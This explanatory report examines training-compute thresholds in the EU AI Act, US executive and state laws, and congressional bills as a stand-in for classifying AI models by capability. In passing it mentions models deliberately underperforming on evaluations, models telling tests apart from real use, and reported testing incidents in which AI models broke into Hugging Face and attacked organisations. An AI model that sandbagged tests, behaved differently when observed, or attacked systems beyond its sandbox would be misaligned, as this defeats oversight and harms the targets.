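# Training-compute thresholds as a checkable substitute for classifying AI models by capability

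## What is a training-compute threshold, and what does it stand in for?

A training-compute threshold is a fixed amount of arithmetic set by law. When a company uses more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the law imposes extra duties for that model or presumes something about it. The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which his successor revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

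Legislators worry about what an AI model can do, for instance whether it could help someone break into a power company's network, but they lack an easy, agreed way to measure that. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, serves as a proxy. People measure it because it tends to move with capability, which is harder to measure. Insurers similarly use a driver's age as a proxy for how the person drives when they price a policy.

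### What the number counts

The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP is a count, like a mile. Chip makers advertise speed, which is FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example with the A100, a chip from Nvidia that many developers have used for training. Its peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running flat out for a week performs

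312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips running for a week, or roughly a thousand running for a year, if they ran at peak speed throughout, which they never do in practice. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. Their estimates assume a rental price for newer chips that they call optimistic, and exclude salaries and all computation outside the final large run.

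A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, developers feed it huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model's predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which a scoring signal rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model to produce answers, called inference, also takes computation, but *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing threshold regimes, found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

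More training compute usually gives a better model because developers can use it to train more parameters on more data. A model with more parameters can represent finer patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to learn. Researchers track the effect through the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts, for example, the next word of a text. As training compute has increased, loss has fallen along fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws, and models with lower loss have usually performed better on useful tasks. These trends were observed in past models and are not guaranteed to hold for future ones, but developers have invested heavily in the expectation that they will. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, or about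 10,000 in all.

Training compute tracks capability more closely among frontier models than across the field as a whole. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences at the frontier but only about a third of the variation across all the models. This gives some support to using a threshold, since legislators are trying to identify frontier models.

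### What a regulator would rather know

The AI Act ultimately targets what it calls high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To apply that definition directly, an official would have to test the new model and the leading ones in the same way, then compare the results. Classifying models by what tests show they can do is called capability-based classification, and it presents immediate difficulties.

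Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. By then, the developer has spent the money, its staff may already be using the model, and a thief could have copied the weights. The results also depend on the tester. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's answers a good deal, and failing to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterward.

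Capability tests also depend on the developer, which usually holds the model and either runs the tests or decides who may. Heim and Koessler point out that a company can choose tests that suit it or let a model underperform on purpose. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because they know little about how companies develop and evaluate their most advanced systems, especially those never released.

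A training-compute threshold replaces a judgement about a model's capability with a calculation of whether its training took more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as 10^25. Two people who agree on what to count should reach roughly the same answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. It also notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides models at a single point. A model trained with 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP is not meaningfully safer than one trained with 1.01 × 10^25.

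### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave a detailed defence of using training compute as a substitute for capability. They start from its correlation with capability, which they acknowledge is loose. More training compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each of these links holds only on average. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The harm a capable model can do also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether it helps defenders more than attackers. They conclude that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

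The case for a threshold therefore has to rest on the other advantages of measuring compute. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, from the planned model size and amount of data, and has good reason to do so carefully when the run costs millions of dollars. Duties such as protecting the weights from theft can therefore apply while training is still under way. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. And because more compute costs more money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms, although falling chip prices will slowly allow more of them to reach it.

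Heim and Koessler's claim that a compute threshold is hard to evade is less secure. With a given set of methods, cutting training compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can game a capability test to get a lower score without weakening the model. But better methods achieve the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler classify this as ordinary progress, not circumvention. That distinction is fair as a matter of motive, but it makes little difference to a regulator, because a capable model below the threshold escapes notice either way.

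They also graded eleven possible measures. Training compute got "medium" for its correlation with risk, below the "medium to high" given to capability tests. It scored better on ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and external checking, and unlike capability, it can be known before development. The two researchers relied on their own judgement for the grades and call the exercise a first pass.

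Given this mixed record, Heim and Koessler recommend that cruder proxies trigger cheaper and more provisional duties. A company whose model exceeds the threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as tighter security, can apply from the start, provided the company may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union. Heim and Koessler think most rules on AI should not depend on training compute at all, since a biased hiring tool, for example, does harm whatever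 its size.

This modest version of the idea has wide support. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. *Beyond Training* accepts it as a useful pre-screen at the training stage but says it governs nothing afterwards. According to a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines call training compute the most suitable approach at present, but an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

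Heim has since narrowed his claim. In 2024 he and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. A year later he and three co-authors wrote a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model into post-training. The four would now count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. They still call training compute the best available proxy, but they say that the link between pre-training and capability has weakened. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, not to track a fixed level of capability, which is a more limited use than many readers of the AI Act might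 assume.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a model above the compute threshold that lacks the capability of concern, and a false negative is a model below the threshold that has it.

Suppose that in late 2024 a regulator had worried only about models trained to work through hard problems in long chains of intermediate steps. OpenAI had released the first of these "reasoning models" that September. No law singles out this ability, but it makes a clear example of how a compute threshold sorts models. The placements above and below the threshold are estimates by Epoch AI.

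| | Reasoning model | Not a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^25 FLOP** | Rightly caught: o1 (probably above) | False positive: GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) |
| **Below 10^25 FLOP** | False negative: o1-mini (probably below) | Rightly left alone: Llama 3 70B (just under) |

The threshold separates o1 from its smaller sibling, though both are the kind of model the regulator has in mind. Whether a threshold is accurate depends on what it is supposed to detect. If the capability of concern were writing fluent, well-informed text on almost any subject, GPT-4 would be correctly caught and Llama 3 70B would arguably be a miss. Under the AI Act, the target also changes over time, because the most advanced models of one year are ordinary the next, so a model can become a false positive without being altered.

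A regulator can also correct false positives more easily than false negatives. When the threshold serves as a first filter, the regulator studies the models above it more closely and can clear the false positives, though this takes time and effort from the company and the regulator's staff. A false negative is not reviewed unless the regulator has another way to reach it. The AI Act provides one by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would also catch more of these models, but it would send many more harmless ones to review.

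### Checking the number and trusting what it indicates

Any assessment of these laws has to ask whether someone other than the developer can check the number, and whether the number indicates the right thing. A measure can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. An inspector could measure the floor area of a data centre to the nearest square metre and learn almost nothing about the models inside. A developer's private test might reveal exactly the dangerous ability that a legislator fears, but no outsider could confirm the result. Training compute is appealing because it seems likely to do tolerably well on both counts.

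*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it compared all rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical means of verifying them. When Heim and Koessler call training compute externally verifiable, they mean something that regulators could arrange. The sources of capability have also shifted since they wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An accurate count of training operations can still leave out the computation at the time of use entirely.

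Some of the data also mix the two questions. Many developers do not publish enough information to calculate their models' training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it for a number of well-known models from their scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. The method also relies on the assumption that compute and capability go together, so its estimates cannot be used as evidence that they do.

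## What happens in EU law when a model passes 10^25 FLOP?

A company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP for the EU market has two weeks to tell the European Commission. The law then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the company takes on extra duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. The legal test is still what the model can do, and passing the threshold only moves the burden of proof from the Commission to the company.

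### Capability as the legal test

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities only by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. It does not list dangerous abilities, set a date for the comparison or specify how many models count as the most advanced. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market. In the text the Future of Life Institute publishes online, that impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

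Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Assessors judge high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" such as benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison between models). Neither condition mentions computation, but under the article's next paragraph a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

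A legal presumption lets an authority draw a conclusion from a fact that is easier to prove, until someone shows the conclusion is wrong. Many legal systems, for instance, presume that a person missing for seven years is dead. Under the presumption in Article 51, the Commission needs only the training-compute figure, and the company has to produce the evidence about capability.

A model below the threshold is not presumed to lack high-impact capabilities. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP equals the leading models, it has such capabilities, and the company behind it must likewise notify the Commission. But no easily checked fact would reveal this, and the company has little reason to volunteer it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines calls this route the "compute threshold condition", which wrongly suggests that the test is the amount of compute.

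In Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the legislators described training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. They also wanted benchmarks to supplement the threshold. The Commission can add benchmarks and change the threshold through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without the full legislative procedure. As of 27 July 2026, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and included no benchmarks.

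### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Under Article 52 of the Act, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or after it becomes known that it will. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the two weeks can start before training does. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out about the model, it may designate the model as one with systemic risk.

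A provider that disagrees with the classification can submit its arguments with the notification. Under Article 52, it must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the requirement for classification. On a strict reading, the provider would have to concede that its model equals the best in the world and then show that it poses no systemic risk anyway. The Commission reads the article more generously. According to its FAQ, a provider may also use evidence to rebut the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

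Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments but does not list what would suffice. Because Article 51 mentions benchmarks as a way to judge capability, the obvious evidence is test results that place the model well behind the leaders. The provider of a new model about as capable as GPT-4 would have a strong case today, because the most advanced models of late 2026 are far more capable. As the most advanced models improve, more providers will be able to contest the classification with ordinary test scores.

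If a company must give notice when it plans a training run, it has no model to test yet and would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models or earlier versions.

The duties still apply while the Commission considers a challenge. If it rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 March and attach any arguments it has. The compute used in training passes 10^25 FLOP in May, and the Commission answers in September. The company is then answerable for everything it should have done since May if its arguments are rejected, while if they are accepted its duties end after four months in which they turned out to be unnecessary. Article 52 sets no deadline for the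 Commission's answer, so a cautious company will comply while it waits.

### What the classification adds

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. As the European Commission summarises them, the provider must:

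- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

Providers of open-source models also lose their exemption from most of the documentation duties. A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or it can propose other means and explain to the Commission why they are adequate.

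After classification, the provider of a model above the threshold still has to test what the model can do, and the results determine how much mitigation it needs. This is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, but the duties are more demanding than the light, provisional ones they had in mind, because all four apply at once based on the presumption.

### Designating a model below the threshold

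For a model below 10^25 FLOP, the burden of proof stays with the Commission, which must use the criteria in Annex XIII. The list in the copy of *Annex XIII* published by Prighter, a compliance firm, starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Compute is therefore part of the evidence even below the threshold, and the Commission may infer it from the cost, duration or energy use of training. Recital 111 adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. In an FAQ on the Act, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that act on a computer with little supervision.

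The European Commission can begin this process itself or in response to its scientific panel, 60 independent experts it recruited to advise on questions such as how to classify models. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate.

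A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. This is slow for a field where the leading models change several times a year.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission designating a model below the threshold, or of a provider above it successfully rebutting the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether providers have never contested the presumption, have tried and failed, or have succeeded in private. The Act has a way to correct both false positives and false negatives, but there is no public evidence yet of how well it works.

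### Two more compute figures in the guidelines

The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so a company first needs to know whether it has one. The Act's definition refers to "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks but gives no way to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that the Commission could not draw up a precise list of the capabilities such a model must have. They instead treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

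Developers typically use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields noted. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

Here too, what a model can do matters more than its training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but is not a general-purpose model, because it does one narrow task. A weather model trained with the same compute does not meet the criterion. It would not become a systemic-risk model even at 10^26 FLOP, since the presumption in Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP that performs a wide range of tasks competently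 is still a general-purpose model. Unlike the Act, the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of additional training. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, if the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The rule does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines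 on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that any further training by that company counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so its duties continue.

Modifiers are supposed to take on duties when they significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third compute threshold is only an indicator of such a change, and it is probably too high. Erben, Negele and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's post-training of its reasoning model R1 took about a quarter as much compute as the training before it. An outside company that did the same to somebody else's base model would stay below the threshold, even though it would have turned an ordinary language model into one that can reason through hard problems. The Commission could still treat the change as significant, but the company would have no clear signal that it had become a provider.

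### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel during that year. Its full powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

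The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which the Future of Life Institute also publishes, has governed these procedures since 10 August 2026. It covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects outside experts and how a company can respond before a fine. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

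Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027.

The threshold has not changed. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which, among other changes, postponed rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. The Commission's online text marks every passage that the package added or changed, and nothing in Articles 51 and 52 is marked. The version of 27 July 2026 still gives the figure as 10^25, so no delegated act had changed it by then, although debate continues about whether one should.

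### Models that never leave the company

A model that passes 10^25 FLOP can still fall outside the Act, at least temporarily. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. However, the duty to notify can start before training, and a model may be dangerous well before its release.

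Two incidents during testing in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over this. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations. The Commission asked the companies for information in October, and formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers. Neither argument depends on how much compute the models used.

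Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has argued that the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, whether to customers or to the company's own staff. On this reading, the Act can apply as soon as employees begin to use a model in their work. The EU AI Act Newsletter, discussing Anthropic's Mythos model, summarised another argument that the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including pre-training, if the company plans to offer it in the EU. That would bring in most commercial models, but it depends on the company's plans, which are harder to check than the amount of compute.

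The Commission's position falls between these readings and a blanket exemption. Its FAQ counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A company that relies on an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial software might well meet that description. A company that keeps the model in a test environment, as OpenAI and Anthropic meant to do, has a much better case for exemption, even if the model escapes that environment. The Court of Justice would make the final decision.

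## Which other laws and bills draw a line by training compute?

Outside the EU, most laws and bills with a compute threshold are American, and most of those set it at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10^26. Under the EU's AI Act, passing 10^25 FLOP only shifts the burden of proof, but the US state laws and the main bill before Congress make the threshold part of the definition of a "frontier model". Whether a general-purpose model counts as one therefore depends on its training compute, whatever tests show. A company cannot rebut the classification, and no official can extend it to a model below the threshold.

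### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 was closer to the European approach. It targeted the "dual-use foundation model", a large general model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order required the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for applying this definition. Until then, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and including them stops a developer from lowering its count by switching number formats.

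A company above the threshold had to tell the federal government about its training plans, how it protected the model weights, who owned them, and the results of adversarial tests. It did not need permission to train or release anything. No model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Department of Commerce had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

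The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power, provided that the machines were in one data centre and connected by fast networking. This threshold is a speed, unlike every other figure in this section, and corresponds to about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at their peak. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. A government that knows where these clusters are has some idea of who could train a very large model, even if nobody reports a training run.

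The threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data was only 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A model trained on them learns which sequences occur in nature and can propose new ones, which is useful for designing medicines but might also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. These models can be dangerous without being good at anything else, and they are usually far smaller than leading language models, so the general threshold would have missed all of them. A given amount of training compute therefore indicates a different level of danger in a model of proteins than in a model of English text, so a single threshold for both would make little sense.

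Few biological models had passed 10^23 FLOP. One was xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University. It came out before the order and took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took just over 10^24, according to the company. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, took roughly 2 × 10^24 and came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

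Evo 2 used about twenty times the compute set by the lower threshold, but its risk probably depended more on the choice of training data. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on such viruses as a result. The word "primarily" also meant that the lower threshold could miss models trained on large amounts of biological data. If a developer trained a general model with 10^25 FLOP and spent a twentieth of that on biological sequences, the biological training would use 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the lower threshold. The developer would still have had nothing to report, because the model was not trained primarily on biological data and its total compute was below the general threshold.

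### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes a second criterion in that version, which covered models trained with less compute if they were expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This criterion was meant to keep up with better algorithms, but it would also have required each developer to predict how its model compared with a hypothetical one, which is the kind of judgement a compute threshold is supposed to avoid.

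The final text dropped that part and added a cost test. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures by regulation. The developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued for violations.

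Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that, because the bill ignored how people used a model, it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something trivial and none to a small one making critical decisions.

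Both complaints describe real weaknesses of the proxy, and ESM3, a specialised model, had already prompted serious questions at a hundredth of the bill's threshold. But exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main change was in what developers had to do. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor, with a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is easier to defend if training compute is a good enough measure for deciding who must publish information, but too rough for deciding who must be able to shut down a model.

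SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses training compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine how much they must do. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report when releasing such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, praised it for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens.

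Because the definition may go out of date, the law requires California's Department of Technology to assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether parties other than the developer could verify the answer. That last criterion is also the main argument for compute thresholds. The department can only recommend a change, whereas the agency in SB 1047 could have made one.

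### New York and the states that followed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up close to California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that exceeded both 10^26 training operations and $100 million in compute cost. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) if their compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended act replaces the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and report every year.

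The change from cost to revenue matters most for young companies. A cost test covers a startup that raises $150 million and spends most of it on one training run, but a revenue test exempts that startup from the heavier duties until its sales are large enough, however capable its model is.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes signs of a consensus around safety frameworks that companies write and publish. It includes Illinois's SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in this trend.

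### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft largely follows the state laws, including their 10^26 threshold, but adds a revenue test for frontier developers in general. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes its transparency duties as applying to large frontier developers, roughly those that train models above the threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

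The two representatives introduced a different version in July, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It is the main AI safety bill before Congress, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It keeps 10^26 and divides developers into three tiers:

- Any frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and disclose critical safety incidents.
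- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess continuously whether it is reducing catastrophic risk enough.

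According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power does not depend on revenue or spending, but it would not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even if tests showed the same danger.

The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so even a laboratory that has spent $3 billion on research would stay in the lowest tier if it had no revenue.

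A second problem is deciding who counts as having trained a model. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute of the original training to that of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that a developer applies to an existing model. SB 53 has nearly the same wording. If a startup downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars, the total is above the threshold, so on a literal reading the startup has become a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading. The question doesn't arise under the EU's one-third rule, which counts only the modifier's own compute.

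The FRONTIER Act requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, but allows only increases. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a threshold, because more small developers can then reach it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the Under Secretary concluded that 10^26 had become too high, Congress would have to lower it. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, so California's yearly review could do little to make up for this restriction.

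Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in a policy framework published that June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

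In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill reportedly uses the same training-compute threshold of 10^25. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that it would require independent evaluators to check the companies' models and would require the Department of Commerce to persuade a federal court before blocking a model.

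| | Compute threshold | Added test | What it triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data; 10^20 FLOP per second for clusters | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| **SB 1047** (California) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, limits on release | Vetoed September 2024 |
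| **SB 53** (California) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Model and incident reports; published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| **RAISE Act** (New York) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| **FRONTIER Act** | 10^26 | Two tiers of revenue and spending | Model and incident reports; then audits; then licensed assessors; emergency orders at every tier | In committee |
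| **Anthropic's draft** | 10^25, as reported | In the June framework: AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | Independent evaluation; a court can block a model | Not introduced |

A lower threshold does not by itself make a law stricter. Anthropic's draft has the lowest general threshold in the table, yet safety advocates attacked it as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it very hard to stop a dangerous model.

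### Would 10^25 reach startups?

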